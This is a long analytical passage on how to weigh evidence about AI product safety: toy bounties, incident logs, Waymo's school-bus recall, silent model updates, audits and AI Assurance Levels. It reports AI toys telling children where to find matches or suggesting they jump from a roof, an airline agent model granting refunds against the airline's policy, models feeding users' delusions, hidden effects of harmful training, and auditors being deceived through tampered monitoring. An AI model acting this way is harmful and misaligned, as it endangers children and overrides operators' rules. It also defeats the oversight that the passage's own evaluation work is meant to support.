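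The reward also affects who looks for faults. If searchers find one failure per 100 hours, a $500 bounty pays about $5 an hour on average, which is unlikely to attract anyone skilled. An unclaimed bounty of that size is therefore some evidence against faults that are easy to find, provided people knew about the offer, but almost none against rarer ones. Like the refund offer discussed earlier, offering the bounty shows that the company expected few claims.

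Someone also has to decide what counts as inappropriate, and the company that pays the reward has an interest in rejecting claims. When testers for Common Sense Media asked Bondu's toy about "four twenty" on an account for a six-year-old, it explained the cultural origin of the cannabis term, which they considered inappropriate for a first-grader. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that the toy also told a tester where to find unsafe objects or chemicals at home, with advice to "ask a grown-up" before touching things like sharp kitchen objects. Bondu could argue that the advice made the answer acceptable. Without a published definition of "inappropriate", nobody can tell whether either reply would have earned the $500. The announcement would be more informative if it gave the definition, the number of people who tried, their total hours and every rejected claim,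 and if an outsider could judge disputes.

Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) quotes a similar claim by Bondu, that in 18 months its trial with families had not produced a "single report of unsafe or inappropriate behavior". Bondu says the trial involved more than 2,200 families and "thousands of hours of play", but even 9,000 hours would be only about four per family. Parents also can't report remarks they didn't hear. In a poll by Common Sense Media, 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, but 33 percent weren't sure whether there had been one.

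The bounty and the family trial concerned what the toy says to a child. The portal was a security fault, which affects who can get into the company's systems and read or change what is there. A parent who read that nobody had ever made the toy misbehave could easily have concluded that it was safe in every sense. Malwarebytes points out that Bondu's statement about its trial did not mention security or privacy. The term "red-teaming" adds to the confusion because it came to AI from computer security, where it means imitating an attacker. A company that uses the term for testing what its toy says can leave buyers thinking that someone has also tried to break into its servers.

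Testing a toy's security and testing what it says can overlap. An intruder who could update the toys' software might have been able to change how they behaved, and ordinary test conversations would not have revealed that risk. But a company needs different testers for each, and should report the results separately. Bondu's privacy page, updated in March 2026, lists regular penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. That is a claim about security, and even a flawless result would not show what the toy tells a six-year-old. The page directs researchers who find a flaw to a customer support address, although Margolis had needed LinkedIn to get a quick response in January. By October, Bondu's *FAQ* gave no reward amount for reports of inappropriate responses and referred readers to Section 9 of a vulnerability disclosure policy.

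## Incident logs and evidence that a repair lasts

A test covers only the conversations testers think to try. Once the owl is on sale, thousands of children will have others, and the best evidence about those is an incident log. This is a dated record of failures in use, how they were found and what the company did about them. A log can also show whether a fault came back, which a single retest can't.

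### What a log should hold

The owl's maker could keep its log in a spreadsheet. One invented entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Failure on May 6, complaint on May 8 |
| System version | Model M, instructions version 14, filter version 3 |
| What happened | 35 minutes into a camping game, the owl told a six-year-old to look for matches near the stove |
| Severity | High on the company's written scale; no injury |
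| Who found it, and how | A parent, reading the transcript in the app |
| Volume of use | 41,000 conversations in May, 3,200 of them longer than 30 minutes |
| Action taken | New instructions (version 15) on May 10, then 40 clean replays of the game |
| Did it return? | Yes, one similar failure on June 2 |

Medical device makers call the last item an effectiveness check. It is easy to neglect because someone has to return to the entry weeks after the family has stopped complaining.

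A count of failures means little without the volume of use. Suppose the maker received 12 complaints from families about knives in November and four in January, after its repair, but bad publicity also cut use from 60,000 conversations a month to 20,000. The complaint rate stayed at one per 5,000 conversations. A scandal often reduces use, and a company can easily mistake the resulting drop in complaints for a successful repair.

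### Failures that nobody reports

Most people who meet a failure probably tell nobody, and a small child may not know that anything went wrong. Suppose users report 1 percent of failures, and every failure is equally likely to lead to a report. After N failures, the chance that the company has received no reports is 0.99^N. That chance falls to 5 percent when:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

If users reported 1 percent of failures, a company with no reports could still have had up to about 300 failures, at 95 percent confidence. At a 10 percent reporting rate, the limit would be about 28.

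A company can estimate its own reporting share by reading a random sample of transcripts. If a sample of 1,000 conversations out of 40,000 contains five failures, the full set probably contains around 200. If parents reported two of those 200, the reporting share is about 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only five failures.

More reports can also be a good sign. Suppose the owl failed 600 times in March, when parents had to find an email address to complain, and they reported 1 percent of the failures. In April the company repaired the owl and added a report button to its app. Failures halved to 300, but parents now reported 5 percent of them, so reports rose from 6 to 15. A buyer who compared only the number of reports would conclude that the repair had made the owl worse. If buyers punish companies for long logs, companies will have a reason not to add the button.

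### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is large and writes its own driving software. Its case is still useful here because an outsider had a detailed record of the failures Waymo said it had fixed.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the error to a software release dated August 20 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case on September 22. After what the company called "successful validation", it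 installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17.

On November 5, the first day of that rollout, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied in a letter on November 20 that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began, including five times after the assurance (Austin ISD, 2025). In one case a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when its buses were busy, and Waymo declined. On November 24, Topka (2025), who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed an appropriate fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed one on December 10.

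The five late violations don't establish that the repair failed, because the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. The 19 videos end on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout continued for three more days. The violations do contradict Waymo's statement to the district that the updates were already in place.

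Violations after November 17 are a fairer test, and there were some. The district had counted 24 violations in total by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of testing, and a district official said two or three more violations followed.

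One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on January 12. The car then queried a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars that weren't Waymo's also passed the bus.

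Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault it described, fewer than the 19 violations Austin alone had recorded by then. Waymo may therefore have removed that fault without stopping its cars from passing buses, which was the result the district cared about.

These counts aren't enough to tell whether the November update helped. Before the update, Austin counted 1.5 violations a week, and it added five in the eight weeks after its letter. If schools were open for about five of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average, but five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may also have changed.

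In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. It also gives Austin's total as 19. If most of those incidents came after the update, they can't be the same 19 as in the district's letter, which is why a count needs a start and an end date.

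*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. If that is right and Austin's cameras kept running, it is good evidence that the cars now commit fewer violations, because at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded dozens in that time. But the improvement would reflect whatever Waymo had changed by March, and the November repair would remain in doubt.

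The check was possible mainly because Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. Its own staff would not have exposed the problem. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had told the district nothing about Waymo cars, and that officials reviewed the footage only after an incident in Atlanta. If none of 19 violations led to a driver's report, the reporting share was probably below 15 percent, even among adults whose job includes watching for such cars. (Austin's buses record about 7,000 illegal passes a year, so drivers may have stopped remarking on them.)

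Texas law also defined the failure, so nobody had to argue about whether a given pass was acceptable. The district mailed Waymo, as the car's owner, a notice of each violation. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that every ticket was paid on time, so the company knew about them. The recall also required Waymo to state publicly which software was at fault and when it had replaced it.

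A toy company faces nothing like this, because the only full record of a toy's conversation in a child's bedroom is usually on the company's own server.

### Making a log harder to edit

A company that keeps its own log can change old entries. One safeguard is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash. If the owl's maker sends a hash of its log to a retailer or a time-stamping service every night, anyone with the log can later confirm that its old entries haven't changed. The retailer can't read the children's conversations from the hash. Giving an outsider a full copy of the log would also protect against deletion, but the conversations could then leak from a second place.

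Reviewing an incident log doesn't reveal incidents that the company never entered. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from other records, such as support emails, refund requests and shop reviews, and check whether each failure in them has a log entry. If the log leaves out 10 percent of such failures, checking 30 of them will find at least one omission 96 percent of the time. The reviewer should also pick conversations at random from the server instead of accepting the company's selection. If the server numbers every conversation in order, deletions leave gaps in the numbering.

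### Privacy

Conversations with children and patients are among the most useful records to keep, but also among the most harmful if they leak, as Bondu's exposed transcripts showed. US law lets online services keep a child's personal information only for as long as reasonably necessary. Curio's 90-day limit on transcripts is therefore sensible, but it also means that nobody can look up the conversation behind a complaint that arrives more than 90 days later.

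The owl's maker could delete recordings and transcripts on schedule but keep the incident entry, with the owl's reply, the versions in use and a short description of the child's request. When a parent reports a failure, the maker could ask permission to keep that conversation until it has evidence that the repair lasts. Removing names before showing a transcript to outsiders is often not enough to hide someone's identity, since a child may mention a school or a brother's illness, and a rare diagnosis can identify a patient. A reviewer may have to read the most sensitive material on the company's own system and take away only notes.

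### Reading the logs

Keeping transcripts helps only if someone reads them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models that played an airline's customer service agent. Two of them, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about the same on completing tasks reliably, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or an upgrade that the airline's policy forbade.

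The logs also confirmed earlier findings that about half of the test's tasks were faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40 percent.

Kirgis and colleagues used AI models to search the logs and people to check the results. These models make mistakes too, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one kind of behavior in a transcript is much easier than doing the whole task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises settling the purpose of the analysis first. A toy maker usually wants to find rare, serious failures, so it should set the search to flag anything doubtful, since a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

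### When the supplier changes the model

All this evidence is about a particular version of a system. A deployer connects its product to the supplier's model through an API, an interface between programs, and requests the model by name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers can change the model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the API.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Graders marked each reply from OpenAI's models for behavior such as feeding a delusion or suggesting outside help. When the team tested the same API name again two months later, the results had completely reversed. The API names they used ended in "latest", so developers had some warning that the model would change, but not of how. They also found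 GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. A deployer therefore can't assume that its product will be as careful as the supplier's own app.

Updates don't reliably make models safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how often attacks succeeded across eight model releases. The success rate rose by 8 percent for OpenAI's GPT models and 10 percent for Anthropic's Claude models, and fell for two other families. For the GPT models, attacks that included images succeeded more often, while text-only attacks succeeded slightly less often.

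A deployer can reduce the risk by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, instead of a general name. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). The paper examined nine suppliers and found that five documented how to request a snapshot, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on offer was the one in its published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible, since one hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash.

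Providers also retire model snapshots. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. When a provider withdraws a model, the deployer has to move to another, as FoloToy apparently did with Kumma, and the old test results no longer apply to the product.

### Triggers for a retest

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for new tests or disclosure: a change in what a model can do or refuses to do, a measurable drift in its behavior, and a change to any component around it, such as a filter. They wrote these for suppliers. For the owl's maker, a workable list would be:

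- the supplier announces a new version or a withdrawal date;
- the company changes its instructions, filter, memory or model settings;
- a weekly set of test questions gives unusual results;
- a family reports the old fault, or a new one of high severity;
- the company starts selling to younger children or in another language;
- three months pass without any of these.

The weekly questions are meant to catch unannounced changes. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for them, the share of requests that get a different kind of outcome from the new version than from the old one, such as an answer instead of a refusal. This measure misses cases where the owl still answers but does so less well, so someone has to grade the answers too. *RADE* recommends running both the fixed set and a fresh one after an update.

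Some answers will differ between runs even if the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts with a null test, which compares two runs of the same model. If 4 percent of the owl's outcomes differ between two runs on the same day, a 5 percent difference next week is no reason for concern, but a 15 percent difference probably is. Kaplan also wants anyone who reports "no change" to state how large a change the test could have missed.

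Kaplan's experiments are a reason to include settings in the list. He trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when up to three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, as long as it reasoned step by step first. Without this reasoning, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A toy company might well switch reasoning off to make replies faster, and its earlier tests would then no longer apply. Kaplan deliberately caused these changes in small models, so the size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain.

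*Test Before You Deploy* recommends that deployers block any update that fails their tests. This works when a company chooses to move from one snapshot to another. If the supplier changes the model behind an unchanged name, the owl is already running the new version by the time a test fails, and the company can only switch models or turn the owl off.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The Act calls the company that sells a system under its own name the "provider" and the organization that uses it the "deployer", so a small firm selling a clinical tool would normally be the provider and the hospital the deployer. Both will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone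 has died. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices. Even then, an AI toy will count as high-risk only if those rules require an outside assessment. A serious incident must also involve actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. If a toy owl told a child where the matches are, no report would be required unless such harm followed.

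California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which may include some talking toys. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how many users or conversations they had. The referral count covers occasions when the safeguard worked, so a company whose chatbot misses most users in crisis could report a low number, which a reader might take to mean that few of its users were in danger.

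### Public incident databases

Some incident records are public. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects cases that people submit, largely from news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. The FDA publishes reports of medical device malfunctions, including those manufacturers must file, but warns that nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

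Buyers can use these databases to find faults that a company would rather not mention. Entries seldom include the system version or the volume of use, and the databases largely miss failures that a company found and quietly repaired. Products that journalists and campaigners have already noticed, such as Kumma, are also more likely to appear. If nobody has tested a toy, finding no incidents listed for it is about as informative as finding no complaints.

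## Review by outsiders

A log on a company's own server helps a buyer only if someone outside the company has examined it. In a third-party review, someone outside the company that deploys a system examines the system or the evidence about it. These reviews vary widely. The owl's maker could hire a consultant, submit to an accredited auditor or open its records to a university researcher. A stranger could also buy an owl and test it without the maker's involvement.

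| Reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who decides what to publish | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | The company | The company | Whatever the contract covers | Usually the company | Narrow scope, gentle wording, silence about bad results |
| Accredited auditor | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | What the standard requires | The standard's rules, often only a certificate or summary | Leniency to win repeat business; missing faults that the standard doesn't cover |
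| Researcher given access | The company, by agreeing to a request | A university or a grant | Logs, settings or test versions, under an agreement | The researcher, often after the company has read a draft | Reliance on records the company picked; caution about losing access |
| Uninvited tester | The tester | The tester's organization | What the product does | The tester | Missing causes and rare faults; too much attention to shocking ones |

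The AI Now Institute calls a review by a contracted firm a second-party audit, even if the firm is well known. Accreditation means an authority has checked the auditor's competence, but the company may still choose and pay the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedents in other industries for "auditors compromised by selection, payment, or employment by auditees".

Researchers with access are more financially independent but depend on the company's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest AI developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An uninvited tester, such as PIRG when it tested the toy Kumma, doesn't need permission but can examine only the product's replies.

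### Checking a policy and checking a fix

To confirm that the owl's maker has a child-safety policy, a reviewer needs a copy of it, and perhaps a few interviews to learn whether the staff follow it. To check that the owl no longer sends children to the knife drawer, the reviewer needs:

- the transcripts of the original failures;
- the old instructions and filter, running on the old model if the supplier still offers it, to confirm that the test exposes the fault;
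- the repaired version, with a way to switch the filter off;
- a record of the messages the server sends to the model, to confirm that the safety instructions go out with every turn;
- the incident log and all transcripts since the repair, from which the reviewer draws a sample;
- several owls bought from ordinary shops.

Testing shop-bought owls guards against what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. A company can change a filter's threshold, the memory or the choice of model without changing the product's name, so an accurate review of a test setup may mislead buyers about the product on sale. Suppose a reviewer finds no failures in 100 conversations on the company's test server and six in 100 with shop-bought owls. If both ran the same version, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3 percent of the time, so customers probably have a different version.

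An uninvited tester has only the last item on the list, while a consultant may have every item but that one. A reviewer who has the whole list can still write a dishonest report. The best evidence on how to prevent that comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plant owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

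Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat took part. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for two years of new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
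3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Toward the end, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

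The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), when the researchers measured it about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants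 under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomize that change separately.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe auditors everywhere face a similar conflict of interest, but they caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Several conditions would have to hold for the results to apply to AI products.

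Someone other than the deployer would have to choose and pay the reviewer. A large retailer could do this for toys by charging every toy company the same fee and picking testers at random from a list. The retailer profits from selling the toys, so it has some reason to prefer lenient testers, though less than the toy's maker does. It would also need enough competent testers to choose from; Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year.

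Back-checks would have to be able to expose a careless or dishonest reviewer. Two competent teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but a toy owl's replies vary from one conversation to the next. If a reviewer reports no failures in 100 conversations and a back-checker finds three in another 100, a split that uneven would occur by luck about a quarter of the time. It would be better to judge reviewers on many products. If a reviewer reports no failures in 1,000 conversations spread across ten toys, and back-checkers find 30 in their own 1,000, luck would not plausibly explain the difference. Both teams would have to use the same written definition of failure and the same version of each toy, since a model update between their visits would spoil the comparison.

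Bad results would also need consequences. If retailers keep selling a toy owl after an honest report of its failures, the maker has little reason to fix it. If they remove only toys that cause a scandal, makers of moderately bad toys may change nothing, like Gujarat's moderately dirty plants.

The Gujarat study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. AI companies have rarely tried anything like the new rules, and they usually still hire their own auditors.

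### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including through recorded video interviews. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a complaint about the company with the US Federal Trade Commission. EPIC (2021) argued that HireVue's tools for measuring traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence" were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

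On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis and published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm it had hired. HireVue (2021) highlighted ORCAA's conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The quotation is accurate, but it concerns fairness and bias and doesn't establish that the software could measure emotional intelligence.

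The announcement also made the audit sound broader than it was. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, ORCAA examined one representative use, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and did not comprehensively audit the company's algorithms. ORCAA (2021) describes meeting HireVue's experts to plan improvements and reviewing documents about how the company prepared, validated and tested its algorithms. That stage ended with lists of tasks for HireVue, and a reader would need a later review to learn whether the company completed them.

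VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that HireVue had already decided to phase out facial analysis by the time of the audit, so the audit didn't prompt that decision. In the same article, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accuses HireVue of mischaracterizing the results and caring more about "favorable press than legitimate introspection". HireVue told SHRM that it had hired ORCAA to examine stakeholders' concerns and how to address them, which is a reasonable purpose for a consultant. Publishing the report also let critics compare the company's description with the findings. HireVue later hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, for a new outside bias audit.

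The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) used the case to ask whether audits were making algorithms less biased or were "simply good PR". One remedy is to make audits compulsory and the results public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) recommends independent audits against clearly defined standards and says the key findings should have to be disclosed. New York City has tried a version of this.

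### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that rely on certain software to choose or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor review it every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish poor results and keep using the software.

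For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion, relies on it alone or uses it to overrule people, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might have an audit it doesn't want to publish. *Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't.

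Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above four-fifths, the rule of thumb that hiring vendors also used in 2019. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept those results private. An employer might decide that withholding an audit would cost less than publishing it, because a fine of up to $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost far more. Most employers lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

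For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and analyzing every published audit they could locate up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked information about some applicants' race or sex, and these gaps could change the result. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening, the women's pass rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's. If another 20 women did not state their sex and all failed, the true ratio would be two-thirds.

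The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address, erasing the old one. In those cases, anyone checking a repair would have had no earlier audit to compare with the new one.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

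The comptroller's second review of the 32 companies was like a back-check in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator. The regulator agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would help because a regulator that reads only posted audits can't learn anything about employers that haven't posted one.

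### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes much deeper reviews for companies that develop the most advanced AI. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
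| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, safety filters on and off, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also incident records, test logs, interviews and some of the system's inner workings | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
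| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including model weights, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

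The proposal was not written for toy companies. If the owl's maker sells 10,000 owls at $100 each, even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would take 30 percent of its revenue. But the format suits the owl well, because an AAL-1 audit spends a few weeks testing a single system with its filters on and off. Much of the expense comes from expert tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the owl's reviewer could leave those tests to whoever audits the supplier.

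One weakness of AAL-1 also matters less for a small company. An audit of one system reveals little about a developer with dozens of others, but Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company whose business is almost entirely that one system. A company that sells only a talking owl qualifies.

A sensible review of the owl would add three checks from AAL-2. The reviewer would confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and read the incident records. Each check would take days at most for a single product. A clinical tool should get something closer to a full AAL-2 review, with interviews and months of logs, because its errors could injure patients. Several hospitals could share the cost. The higher levels make little sense for either company, since they are largely designed to expose secret training of models, and a deployer normally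 doesn't train models. It also can't give an auditor the supplier's weights.

The proposal's rules on independence fit small deployers less well. It asks only for standard conflict-of-interest disclosures at AAL-1, and it doesn't require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor until AAL-3. Yet auditors in Gujarat misreported even fairly simple measurements when the plant chose and paid them. A third party should therefore pay small deployers' auditors even at AAL-1, the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors.

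### Common Sense Media's toy tests

Uninvited testers avoid the payment problem because they don't need the company's money or consent. In January 2026, Common Sense Media published tests of three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rated the risk of AI toys in general "unacceptable". Its researchers talked to the toys using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions and played freely, then judged the replies by the organization's standards for what suits each age.

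In *AI Toys*, Common Sense Media rated 27 percent of outputs inappropriate, but the report doesn't state how many outputs were graded, how many graders judged each one or how often the graders agreed. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 19 to 36 percent if 27 of 100 outputs were inappropriate, and 24 to 30 percent if 270 of 1,000 were. On the assessment's website, Common Sense Media promises "every test prompt and result" in the full report, but the report contains only selected exchanges.

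There is no separate figure for each toy either. If the testers graded equal numbers of replies from each, a combined rate of 27 percent could come from three toys at 27 percent or from toys at 5, 16 and 60 percent. WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media* explains that the organization wanted to assess the overall risk and was not publishing individual ratings. That is reasonable for advising parents about a whole category, but a company couldn't use the combined figure to show that it had fixed one toy.

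The publicity made the figure sound like a rate for ordinary play. In its press release, Common Sense Media (2026) stated that 27 percent of toy outputs were inappropriate, without mentioning that many came from questions designed to probe the toys' limits. The report also contrasts the figure with the 4 percent of polled parents who had noticed an inappropriate remark, and concludes that "the actual rate is much higher". But the 4 percent is a share of parents, not of replies. If 27 percent of replies in ordinary play were inappropriate and failures were independent, 96 percent of children would hear at least one within ten replies. Parents miss a lot of what the toys say, but probably not enough for only 4 percent to have noticed an inappropriate remark.

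The individual transcripts are better evidence that the toys have faults. A tester posing as an eight-year-old told Miko 3 about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The toy suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe.

Common Sense Media has since described its methods more fully in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. It says its testers often repeat prompts, show companies the findings before publication and consider factual corrections, but don't let companies edit or approve the report. It also discloses that some of the institute's money comes from makers of products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence, but readers should weigh that funding as they would a consultant's fee.

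### Do uninvited testers pick the worst examples?

Toy companies can reasonably complain that campaigners and journalists publish the most shocking conversation they had and leave out the dull ones. A group that wants parents to avoid AI toys also has little reason to publicize good results. The companies are right about failure rates, so a buyer shouldn't estimate them from news reports.

The complaint that testers select their evidence has less force against a claim that a fault exists, since one genuine transcript can prove it. Testers can largely answer the rest of the complaint by writing their questions in advance and publishing every conversation, including the good ones. The company can answer it too, because its server normally holds the testers' conversations. If the owl failed in one of 80 conversations, its maker could ask the testers for permission to publish them all. Companies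 also select their evidence, usually to flatter their products, so a buyer learns most when both the outsider and the company have published everything.

### Cost, delay and legal risk

Small companies also object that outside reviews are too expensive and too slow. They are right about AAL-1 prices, but reviewing one repair is a smaller job. If 200 hour-long conversations cost $8,000 in testers' wages, and grading and a report cost another $7,000, the review would add $1.50 to the cost of each of 10,000 owls. Five testers could finish the conversations in a week, about as long as FoloToy took to restore sales of Kumma.

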